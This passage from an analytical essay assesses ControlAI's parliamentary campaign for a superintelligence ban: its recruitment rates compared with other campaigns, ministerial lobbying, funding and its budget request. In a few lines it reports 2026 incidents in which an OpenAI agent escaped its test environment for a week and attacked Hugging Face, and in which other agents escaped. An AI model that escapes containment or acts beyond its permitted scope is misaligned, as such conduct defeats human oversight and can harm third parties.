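The claim about efficiency comes from simple division. About three advisers worked on the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures for 16 months:

3 × 16 ÷ 12 = 4 staff-years

125 ÷ 4 ≈ 31 signatures per staff-year

However, 32 of those signatories sit in the devolved legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's supporters are at Westminster. At Westminster, ControlAI won 93 signatories in four staff-years, or about 23 per staff-year. Zero Hour won 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years with one or two people on parliamentary work, or between 22 and 45 per staff-year. ControlAI's rate is therefore level with the bottom of Zero Hour's range. The table repeats the calculation for the campaigns that recruited parliamentarians, using the staff numbers that lgonza and the co-author give.

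| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Per year | Per parliamentary staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
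| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI won supporters clearly faster than Zero Hour overall, but its lead comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Both campaigns won about 35 MPs a year. ControlAI won 46 or 47 in 16 months, and Zero Hour won 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge won MPs more than twice as fast as either.

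ControlAI's advisers spent much of their time on lawmakers who weren't MPs, so counting all its staff time gives an unfairly low figure of about 12 MPs per staff-year. Roughly a third of the people in García Martínez's briefings were MPs. If a third of the staff time went to MPs, the figure is about 35, as good as any campaign's in the table. These figures are too rough to rank ControlAI above or below its closest rivals.

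The comparison also depends on who is counted. Zero Hour has about 15 people, mostly volunteers, and won about three supporters a year for each of them. ControlAI won between six and ten a year for each of its 9 to 15 staff. That favours ControlAI, but a volunteer may give only a few hours a week. On the other hand, some of ControlAI's employees were working on other countries.

The comparison also depends on the dates used. lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, whereas ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November. Adding two months to the period, which ends in early May 2026, would lower the figure of 31 to about 28. They also measured ControlAI near its fastest and Zero Hour over its whole life, including the 2024 general election, which replaced about half the Commons. By the end of July 2026, ControlAI had only slightly more than 125 supporters, so its average had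 fallen to about 75 a year.

They also compare ControlAI's share of parliamentarians, 8.9%, with the Palestine campaign's 6.8% of councillors. A share of 8.9% would mean Britain has about 1,400 parliamentarians, but the five chambers have well over 1,500, so the true share is at most about 8%.

### Did ControlAI start from nothing?

lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI began with none of the advantages the other campaigns had, such as insider founders, existing contacts, favourable public opinion or celebrity backers. If so, matching the others would be more impressive than the raw numbers suggest. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and the singer Thom Yorke helped to launch the Big Ask.

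ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge, but the comparison overstates the difference. In 2023 Connor Leahy had already lobbied British policymakers, and ControlAI had campaigned around the Bletchley summit. The overstatement is even clearer for public opinion. The comparison lists 61% public support for a referendum before the launch as an advantage for the People's Pledge, but ControlAI's 2023 poll found almost the same level of support for a ban. People probably cared far more about Europe than about AI, and that is a better reason to treat the two cases differently than the percentage.

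The comparison also leaves out Labour's manifesto promise. A campaign has an opening when ministers have already promised what it wants. The People's Pledge lacked that opening because the Conservative leadership in October 2011 told its MPs to vote against a referendum, though 81 of them rebelled.

The talk of extinction was new. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, was the only serving legislator lgonza and the co-author could find who had signed a public statement on it before the campaign. Within about a year, more than 100 British lawmakers signed a statement that mentions extinction, which is ControlAI's most impressive result.

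### Why the Big Ask is the harder standard

The Big Ask is the campaign ControlAI should most want to imitate, because it won. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law in November 2008. It was the first binding national climate law in the world, so Friends of the Earth, like ControlAI, was asking for something no country had done. The campaign did poorly on signatures per staff-year, though. It used 10 to 20 parliamentary staff and got 412 signatures on an early day motion, which MPs sign to show support and the Commons hardly ever debates.

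lgonza and the co-author note that the Big Ask had its bill in the Queen's Speech after 18 months, while ControlAI had 125 signatures after 16. These are very different achievements. A government bill comes with debating time and a majority to pass it. Eighteen months after ControlAI began its briefings, it had an amendment that ministers had not accepted. That does not show the campaign has failed, since the Big Ask took three and a half years to get its law and ControlAI has had about two. A useful target would be a government bill on frontier AI by the middle of 2028.

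The Big Ask also had many more supporters. Its 412 signatories were 64% of all MPs, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 300 for each one. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent little more than 10,000 emails, which would be about 15 for each MP even if every one had gone to the Commons. A backbencher can ignore 15 messages more easily than 300, especially in a marginal seat. More than 100 other organisations also backed the Big Ask, from outside the group of people already worried about climate change.

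lgonza and the co-author admit that the campaigns that changed the law or the constitution had built support among the public as well as in Parliament. Briefings are a cheap way to find the first hundred supporters. They may be a poor way to find the next three hundred, who have less interest in AI and more reason to follow their party.

### What a signature is worth

The comparison rates the commitment demanded by ControlAI's statement as high, equal to that of Zero Hour's bill and above that of the People's Pledge. This is hard to accept, because the comparison puts "publicly backing specific legislation" at the top of its scale, on the grounds that it can damage a career. Zero Hour's supporters did that, but ControlAI's signatories asked ministers to keep a promise to regulate and did not say what the law should contain. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters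 of this generation* (2025), one signatory quoted only the statement's sentence about the promised regulation and added "whatever shape it takes".

Baroness Berger, who is prominent in the campaign, has a different aim from ControlAI's. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI, as well as official recognition that superintelligence threatens security. The two aims are compatible if the investment goes into specialised systems. But she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and a minister could respond by funding a larger British model.

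The coalition of 44 MPs on ControlAI's list crosses party lines, as ControlAI says, but it is strongest among MPs with the least influence over ministers. The list includes all four MPs who won seats for Plaid Cymru in 2024 and all four who won for the Greens, but only one of 72 Liberal Democrats and three of 121 Conservatives. Twenty-five won their seats for Labour, about 6% of the party's MPs. Four of those, John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan, had already lost the Labour whip for a time after voting against the government.

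The September 2026 letter from more than 70 MPs and peers is better evidence of support for a ban, because it backed a named bill. The statement had also been signed by 32 members of devolved legislatures, so the letter is best compared with the statement's 93 signatories at Westminster. If everyone who signed the letter had been among those 93, about three quarters of the 93 would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. The true share is lower, because not everyone who signed the letter is on the statement's published list. Of the names Stan reports, McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Lord Butler had signed both, but Baroness Benjamin is not on that list.

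The letter reflects well on ControlAI's method, however many of its signatories had also signed the earlier, milder statement. If many had, the milder statement led them towards a much stronger one, and if few had, dozens of lawmakers outside the original coalition now support a ban. ControlAI has published both lists, so anyone could check the overlap by matching the names.

Fewer lawmakers have backed a detailed legal text. Eleven MPs co-sponsored NC12, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement, according to lgonza and the co-author. An amendment needs only a few sponsors, so other MPs may have been willing to back it. But no recorded vote has yet shown how many of the 46 or 47 signatories would defy their party over AI.

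### What else was worrying lawmakers?

Lawmakers had several other reasons to worry about AI during the campaign, but two of them came too late to explain most of the signatures. The head of MI5 gave his warning about AI that might evade human control only a few weeks before early November 2025, when ControlAI had 85 supporters. Companies disclosed the most alarming incidents in the summer of 2026, after the list had reached 125. ControlAI wrote the text, asked people to sign it and met many of them, so it deserves most of the credit for the list.

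ControlAI and MI5 share the credit for what followed. Fairfax built his question to ministers around MI5's warning, which carries more weight with a government than a campaign group's briefing. The warning gave him an occasion to ask, and ControlAI supplied much of the argument. It is hard to say whether he would have gone ahead with only one of them.

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, was campaigning for the same goal. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people signed it (the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter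 #65* quotes the text). Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, credits the call to a broad coalition that included ControlAI. He uses the same test of scientific consensus, so his case for a moratorium owes at least something to the institute.

AI companies have also helped ControlAI's campaign. Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause under certain conditions, and later called for robust safeguards under American leadership. Anthropic said its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release. ControlAI relies on such statements in its briefings, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the companies. A lawmaker who signs because of what company heads have said might not have heard it without ControlAI.

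ControlAI had finished a draft of the bill by May, so that summer's AI incidents did not prompt it, but they gave MPs a much better reason to support it. When OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July, it had reportedly been outside its test environment for a week before OpenAI noticed, by which time someone had already told the FBI. Berger complained to Ahmed that she had to scroll far down the news to find the story. Sobel called the summer's events "an early warning shot" when he argued for his bill. According to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, the September letter was also influenced by recent estimates from experts, one of them an Anthropic employee, who put the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity above 10%.

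The change in Kanishka Narayan's language is the best evidence that events moved ministers more than the campaign did. When he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on 25 February 2026, ControlAI already had more than 110 supporters and had helped with two Lords debates in the previous two months. He still told the committee that AI was not "some radically new magical thing", and he was glad that international discussion had moved away from abstract, long-term risks. ControlAI had been briefing backbenchers for more than a year by September, but Narayan warned Parliament about the control of AI only that month, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped.

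American politics supports the same reading. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI had met only a small fraction of Congress by the spring. If a senator could take up the idea with so little help from ControlAI, some British MPs would probably have done so without the campaign, though perhaps later and with no 42-clause draft to introduce.

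Other lawmakers wanted AI legislation for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026), a record of proceedings on 3 February, includes a letter to the government requesting a law focused wholly on AI, sent after people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised images. If Labour keeps its promise to regulate AI, anger over such images may have influenced the decision as much as fear of extinction did.

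### Whom ministers met

ControlAI's influence on ministers is also doubtful because it has hardly met any. In official records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 industry meetings with ministers and about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, industry had 314 meetings, about five a week, and ControlAI had none.

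The department held 8.7 meetings with industry for every meeting with anyone else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. (These figures are inconsistent, since a ratio of 8.7 to one implies 36 outside meetings, while 28 would make the ratio about 11 to one.) Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which hired three each. The official records leave out special advisers, informal contacts and the companies' own lobbyists, so the real gap could be larger.

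The figures of 530 and one are not comparable measures of the two sides' efforts. ControlAI chose to spend its time on backbenchers, whose meetings do not appear in those records, and many of the companies' meetings may have concerned data centres, jobs or government contracts, which ministers have good reasons to discuss. Still, the people who decide whether to regulate AI have heard far more from companies that would bear the cost than from anyone who wants a ban. In December 2025, officials said they must avoid hindering innovation, while campaigners blamed American pressure and industry lobbying for the lack of a law, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025).

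ControlAI had presented its draft bill at the prime minister's office by May 2026, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. Burnham took over in July, and many of the advisers who heard the briefing had probably left by the time he faced the question.

### What would show ControlAI's share?

lgonza and the co-author concede that some signatories might have reached the same views without a briefing. Their answer is that lawmakers had spoken out so strongly on extinction only in Britain, so ControlAI must have been the main cause. In May 2026 that was a fair argument, though Britain was also unusual in having hosted the Bletchley summit, created AISI and elected a government that had promised to regulate. It has become weaker since American politicians proposed a ban of their own.

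Parliament's record could provide a better test. A researcher could count how often each briefed lawmaker mentioned superintelligence or loss of control before and after the meeting, and compare them with similar lawmakers who never had one. The comparison would have to allow for lawmakers who accept an invitation being more interested already, and separate out those who had long worked on the subject. For example, Lord Clement-Jones chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017, and Viscount Camrose was minister for AI during the Bletchley summit. Both already knew the subject without ControlAI's help, though the campaign may have changed what they said about it.

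A fairer test would be to choose the order of invitations at random. It is too late to do this in Britain, where ControlAI has already written to every lawmaker, but Andrea Miotti plans to expand to every G7 country. ControlAI could invite a random half of a legislature first, wait six months, then compare what the two halves had said and signed. Everyone would still get an invitation, and other influences, such as news of an escaped agent, would reach both halves equally.

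None of this would show why Burnham acted. Finding out would require the advice civil servants gave him before he announced his G20 plans, or an account from an adviser who was there. The timing fits the September letter, but Sobel had already publicly suggested using the G20, and a prime minister about to chair it in a year of AI scares might have thought of it himself. ControlAI's claim to have influenced the policy would be much stronger if the official papers discuss the letter at length, but weak if they mainly cite AISI and the summer's incidents.

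### Do extinction warnings do harm?

Some critics think that ControlAI's central message draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Narayan gave the government's version of this view in February. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he says that ministers can regulate better when people talk about particular harms. He called the Bletchley discussions "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people. He preferred that month's summit in India, where there were 250,000 participants and governments discussed child safety and violence against women.

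The complaint that extinction is too vague to regulate was more convincing in February than it is now. A model breaking out of its test environment is a specific harm, and Narayan himself later described several such harms to Parliament. ControlAI's proposals on licences, emergency shutdowns and automated research are also specific enough for a minister to accept or reject. But the incidents of 2026 are evidence that companies can lose control of an AI for a week, which falls far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

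There is little sign that the campaign has pushed other AI harms off the agenda. Lord Alton chaired Narayan's hearing and Sir Desmond Swayne questioned Narayan there. Both had already signed ControlAI's statement, yet Alton used the session to raise the case of a young person who killed himself after consulting AI. Their committee later demanded a comprehensive AI bill to deal with threats to human rights (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). For now, the campaign and efforts to address other AI harms help each other, because both need the government to introduce a law.

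Campaigns on extinction risk and on other AI harms could end up competing for limited space in a bill and for ministers' limited patience. A law on harmful chatbots might let the government say it had kept its promise without restricting the development of superintelligence. The reverse is also possible. ControlAI's refusal to campaign on anything except extinction makes sense as a defence against the first outcome, but it gives people who care most about bias or sexual images little reason to fight for the clauses ControlAI wants.

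Extinction warnings could also damage their supporters' credibility. ControlAI says superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If nothing has happened by 2031, a lawmaker who repeated that warning may look foolish, even though ControlAI said only that it could happen, and colleagues may then dismiss a better-founded warning. ControlAI can reply that a warning is useful only before the danger arrives, and that a former defence secretary and a former head of the civil service were willing to sign its statement. Imprecise descriptions of what supporters signed are also a risk, but one that is easier to avoid. Someone who asked for regulation and then reads that they had recognised the risk of extinction may be slower to sign the next letter.

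The signatures don't show how many lawmakers the message put off. About nine in ten British lawmakers never came to a meeting. Most were probably busy, but some may have deleted the email because it mentioned extinction. ControlAI could easily test this in the next country by sending half the offices an invitation that mentions extinction and the other half one about national security, then comparing the number of replies.

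## Who pays for ControlAI, and how does it differ from a research organisation?

In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues asked donors to give ControlAI about $50 million a year, with a range of roughly $30 million to $80 million. They did not say how much ControlAI already receives or from whom, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase they are asking for.

### The money on record

The best source for a donor's name is Germany's lobby register, where lobbyists must report their main sources of income to the federal parliament (Bundestag, 2026). ControlAI registered in January 2026 from a Washington address, so the entry probably covers its American body and not the British company. The registered body received between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025. One donor, Secure Future Research, gave an amount in the same range for ControlAI's general work, so it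 supplied nearly all of the money. The entry does not list the people behind Secure Future Research.

That gift would pay for about one employee, and ControlAI had between 9 and 15. Most of its income probably goes through the British company, where it is harder to trace because a company this small may file only a balance sheet at Companies House. It doesn't have to publish its income or name its donors.

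In the 2025 impact report, Andrea Miotti describes "a small budget compared to the scale of the problem" but gives no amount. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, a machine-written reference page, reports that the group was trying to raise £1 million around the turn of the year and had disclosed no major funders. The page is a weak source, but the sum is plausible for an organisation of this size.

A rough estimate of ControlAI's costs could assume that each employee costs $100,000 a year, including taxes and office space. Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI's messages have had about 200 million views so far, and that a thousand advert views on YouTube cost about $9 on average.

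Staff: 9 to 15 × $100,000 = $0.9 million to $1.5 million

Advertising: 200 million ÷ 1,000 × $9 = $1.8 million

The advertising figure is probably too high because some of those views were free. ControlAI also pays for opinion polls and, according to Miotti and colleagues, for some of its work with video creators. A budget of $1 million to $4 million a year therefore seems likely, and $50 million would be at least 12 times as much.

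### Is Jaan Tallinn a backer?

The press has named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, as a backer of ControlAI, but his published grants don't confirm it. Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators recommend how much each applicant should get. ControlAI is not on the fund's list for 2026, in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers $34.3 million of grants, or in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which covers $19 million. It was also not among the recipients of the grants Tallinn made in 2024 through the fund's *Initiative Committee*, which chooses recipients without waiting for applications.

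These lists do not rule out Tallinn as a funder. They would not show a gift made in 2023, when ControlAI launched, and the fund's donors can also give money separately.

ControlAI's absence is still a little surprising, because the fund supports groups with similar aims. In 2026 it recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The money came from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2025 it recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) like ControlAI's American body. So neither ControlAI's message nor its legal form would have disqualified it. The evaluators may have turned it down, or it may never have applied.

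### What would $50 million buy?

Miotti and colleagues would spend about $16 million of the $50 million on advertising space. They would hire 18 people to brief Congress, six to brief state legislatures and about six to run the advertising. They would more than triple the British work, and build teams as large as the present British one in every other G7 country and at the European Union. With another $5 million, they could place an advocate in many more countries, including most of the G20.

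ControlAI does not give costs for most of this. Staff on the advertising team would earn between $100,000 and $200,000, and the most senior employees about $350,000. Even if all 30 of the new posts listed above cost $350,000 each, they would come to $10.5 million. Advertising space would bring the total to $26.5 million, leaving $23.5 million of the $50 million for the other countries, local groups, lawyers and everything else. A donor would want to see how ControlAI would divide up that remainder.

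ControlAI has not published a separate target for 2027. In August 2026 it still described briefings in only four countries, so it had probably not raised close to $50 million by then.

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million, though they admit that these percentages are mostly gut feeling. On those figures, each of the first ten percentage points costs $5 million a year, and each of the next 20 costs $22.5 million. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader complained that the article did not explain why a figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another replied that people in that community state gut feelings as percentages all the time.

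A footnote does list the conditions that Miotti and colleagues had in mind, which makes the 10% easier to examine:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its estimates of costs, such as the price of advertising, hold up.
3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
4. Superintelligence becomes one of the top ten political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
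5. Governments act on a correct understanding of the risk.
6. The United States and China join a ban, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

If each condition were equally likely once the earlier ones had been met, each would need a chance of about 68% to give 10% overall (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). That seems high for the fourth and sixth. Giving those two 30% each and the other four 80% each reduces the total to about 4% (0.3² × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.04). Someone who thinks extinction is likely might still pay $50 million a year for a 4% chance of preventing it. The difference between 4% and 10% matters more to a donor choosing between ControlAI and another group.

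The budget also depends on few people spending money on the other side. Miotti and colleagues compare it with the roughly $400 million spent on American abortion campaigns in 2024 and the $220 million spent on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure on the rights of app-based drivers. They expect to need far less because hardly anyone wants to die from superintelligence. But AI companies would lose a great deal from a ban, and they could oppose it without defending extinction, for example by saying that the risk is small or that China would build superintelligence first.

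### What the law allows

ControlAI can lobby as much as it likes in Britain, where it is a company limited by guarantee. The main restriction applies before a general election, when a group must register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on campaigning that could reasonably look like an attempt to influence voters. The commission also enforces spending limits.

The UK register of consultant lobbyists does not cover ControlAI. It covers people whom clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run government departments. If ControlAI hired a firm to write to the technology secretary, the firm would have to register and name ControlAI as its client. A ControlAI employee could send the same letter without registering, because they would be speaking for their own organisation. The reasoning behind the law was that a minister can see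 whom an employee represents, whereas a consultant might be working for anyone. Nobody has to register to contact backbenchers.

AI companies benefit from the same gap, since the figures that lgonza and a co-author took from the register omit the companies' own lobbyists. The register gives an incomplete picture of who is lobbying on both sides, and it does not show who funds an organisation that lobbies for itself.

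ControlAI's American body is a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby and can also support election candidates, provided that supporting candidates is not its main activity. It does not have to make its donors' names public. Most American research organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3), which can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. Donors can deduct gifts to these charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to ControlAI. For an American who pays tax at 35%, a fully deductible gift of $100,000 to a research charity costs $65,000 after tax, while the same gift to ControlAI costs the full $100,000.

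American law also requires organisations to register their own lobbyists once they pass certain thresholds for time and spending. Canada publishes records of many individual meetings between lobbyists and lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues say that their only Canadian employee held more meetings with representatives in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate. Anyone can check that claim against the Canadian register, but Britain has no equivalent record of ControlAI's meetings with backbenchers.

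### A campaign, a company and a research group

ControlAI's people came from Conjecture, but the two organisations did different work and answered to different people. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, is a useful third comparison. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, GovAI aims to help decision-makers handle the arrival of advanced AI. GovAI is an American charity, so anyone can also read its annual tax return.

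| | ControlAI | Conjecture | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and sources | Donations; the total and most donors are undisclosed | Money from private investors | Grants and donations, including up to $826,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 |
| Staff | Mostly advocates and policy advisers | Mostly engineers and AI researchers | Researchers, and staff who run training programmes |
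| What it produces | Briefings, draft laws, videos and tools for contacting lawmakers | AI alignment research and software | Policy research and trained researchers |
| Audience | Lawmakers, journalists and the public | Investors, customers and other AI researchers | Decision-makers and other researchers |
| Measure of success | Signatures, public declarations and meetings | Technology that works and makes money | Good research that policymakers use |
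| How errors come to light | Outside critics, or a vote that shows less support than expected | Failed experiments, or investors who stop paying | Criticism from other researchers |

ControlAI has few researchers. An earlier staff list on its website has nine people: Miotti, the heads of advocacy and operations, two policy advisers, two policy researchers, an analyst and a campaigns strategist. In the later version of the page, ControlAI says it operates "like a startup" and puts "real-world results over long-term research".

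Comparing ControlAI with a start-up overstates what a signature achieves, because a signature doesn't secure the ban ControlAI wants in the way that a sale brings in the money a company wants. ControlAI's donors also aren't the people it is trying to persuade, so they can't tell from their own experience whether a briefing was any good, as customers can with software they have bought.

Miotti and colleagues argue that clear numbers leave staff with "no danger" of fooling themselves about their progress. Staff can be sure of the count but still misjudge what it means. An adviser who wins ten signatures in a month might wrongly conclude that ten lawmakers now care about superintelligence, when all ten signed to be polite. ControlAI's count of public declarations deals with part of this problem, because staff cannot raise it by drifting into easier subjects such as job losses. But a speech that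 follows a briefing may have had another cause.

A research group can find its mistakes more easily than ControlAI can. If GovAI published a poor estimate of how much computing power a dangerous model needs, another researcher could check the working and publish a correction. ControlAI gets similar scrutiny when it publishes detailed proposals. Critics could find vague definitions in A Narrow Path, and anyone can find the faulty cross-reference in the draft bill. Its briefings to MPs get much less scrutiny, because only the people in the room hear them. Publishing the slides and the standard answers to common questions would take ControlAI little effort and let experts correct them.

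But a correct paper may change nothing, and research groups also count things that are easy to count. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which does legal research and advises governments, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that its staff grew from 20 to 28, applications for a fellowship rose to 9.5 times the previous year's number, and more than 200 people attended its main events. Like ControlAI's signatures, these numbers don't show that any law got better.

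The same report has stronger evidence of influence. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Someone in that position can affect the wording of rules that companies will follow, which ControlAI has not yet managed in Britain. But an adviser mostly answers questions officials have already decided to ask. European officials were not asking how to ban superintelligence, and a legal adviser could not easily have made them ask. ControlAI can put that question to hundreds of lawmakers, even if it depends on others to work out a good answer.

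### Do the donors limit ControlAI's independence?

ControlAI asks individuals to give only if they can afford $100,000 or more, and it is not set up to take smaller donations. It has therefore chosen to depend on a few rich people. On a budget of $2 million, someone who gave $500,000 would be paying for a quarter of the work. Such a donor could influence the staff without giving any orders, because the staff would know how much funding they would lose if the donor left.

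Donors probably did not create ControlAI's central belief. Leahy and Miotti were warning about extinction before the group was a year old, and people who agreed with them had a reason to fund that work. The greater risk is that nobody who pays for the work has a reason to question it. A donor who expects superintelligence to kill everyone is unlikely to complain that a briefing overstated the danger, but might well object to a compromise. If ministers offered a bill with compulsory safety tests but no ban, donors who regard half-measures as harmful could make it harder for ControlAI to support it, even if it was the best bill available.

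Miotti and colleagues don't directly discuss donors' influence in their appeal. The closest they come is ControlAI's rule of working only on extinction risk. This would help against a donor who wanted ControlAI to work on something else, but not against one who shares its view and wants it to be less willing to compromise. Miotti and colleagues also say they believe in "honesty, openness, and democracy", and that with $500 million they would like to fund groups with other approaches, provided those groups respected the same principles. That might bring in more disagreement, although ControlAI would still choose which critics to fund.

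The commitment to openness is hard to reconcile with keeping most donors' names private. According to Longterm Wiki, ControlAI has criticised Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, as undemocratic for leaving too much to a small group of trusted people. Donors to a controversial cause can have good reasons for wanting privacy, and many British campaign groups do not publish a full list. But ControlAI asks lawmakers to put their names and photographs on its website, so they could fairly ask who funds it. Tallinn, for instance, was an early investor in Anthropic, so if he did support ControlAI, a lawmaker might want to know that before a briefing on how to regulate AI companies.

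Small donations would make ControlAI less dependent on any one person. Miotti and colleagues say that about 2% of their subscribers act when ControlAI emails them to ask for help. If 2% of 200,000 subscribers gave $10 a month, ControlAI would receive $480,000 a year:

200,000 × 0.02 × $10 × 12 = $480,000

Fewer people would probably give money than send an email, so this figure is optimistic. It would cover about a quarter of a $2 million budget but only 1% of a $50 million one. To grow, ControlAI will increasingly need very large gifts.

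Research groups have the same problem. Tallinn was the only funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds for 2024 and 2025, and he supported dozens of them. In 2025 the fund tried to make its grantees less dependent by offering some of the money only if they raised more elsewhere. It pledged GovAI 25 cents for each dollar from other donors, up to $696,000, so GovAI had to raise nearly $2.8 million to collect the full amount. A donor to ControlAI could set a similar condition. ControlAI could also publish the names of its large British donors now, as German law already requires its American body to do.
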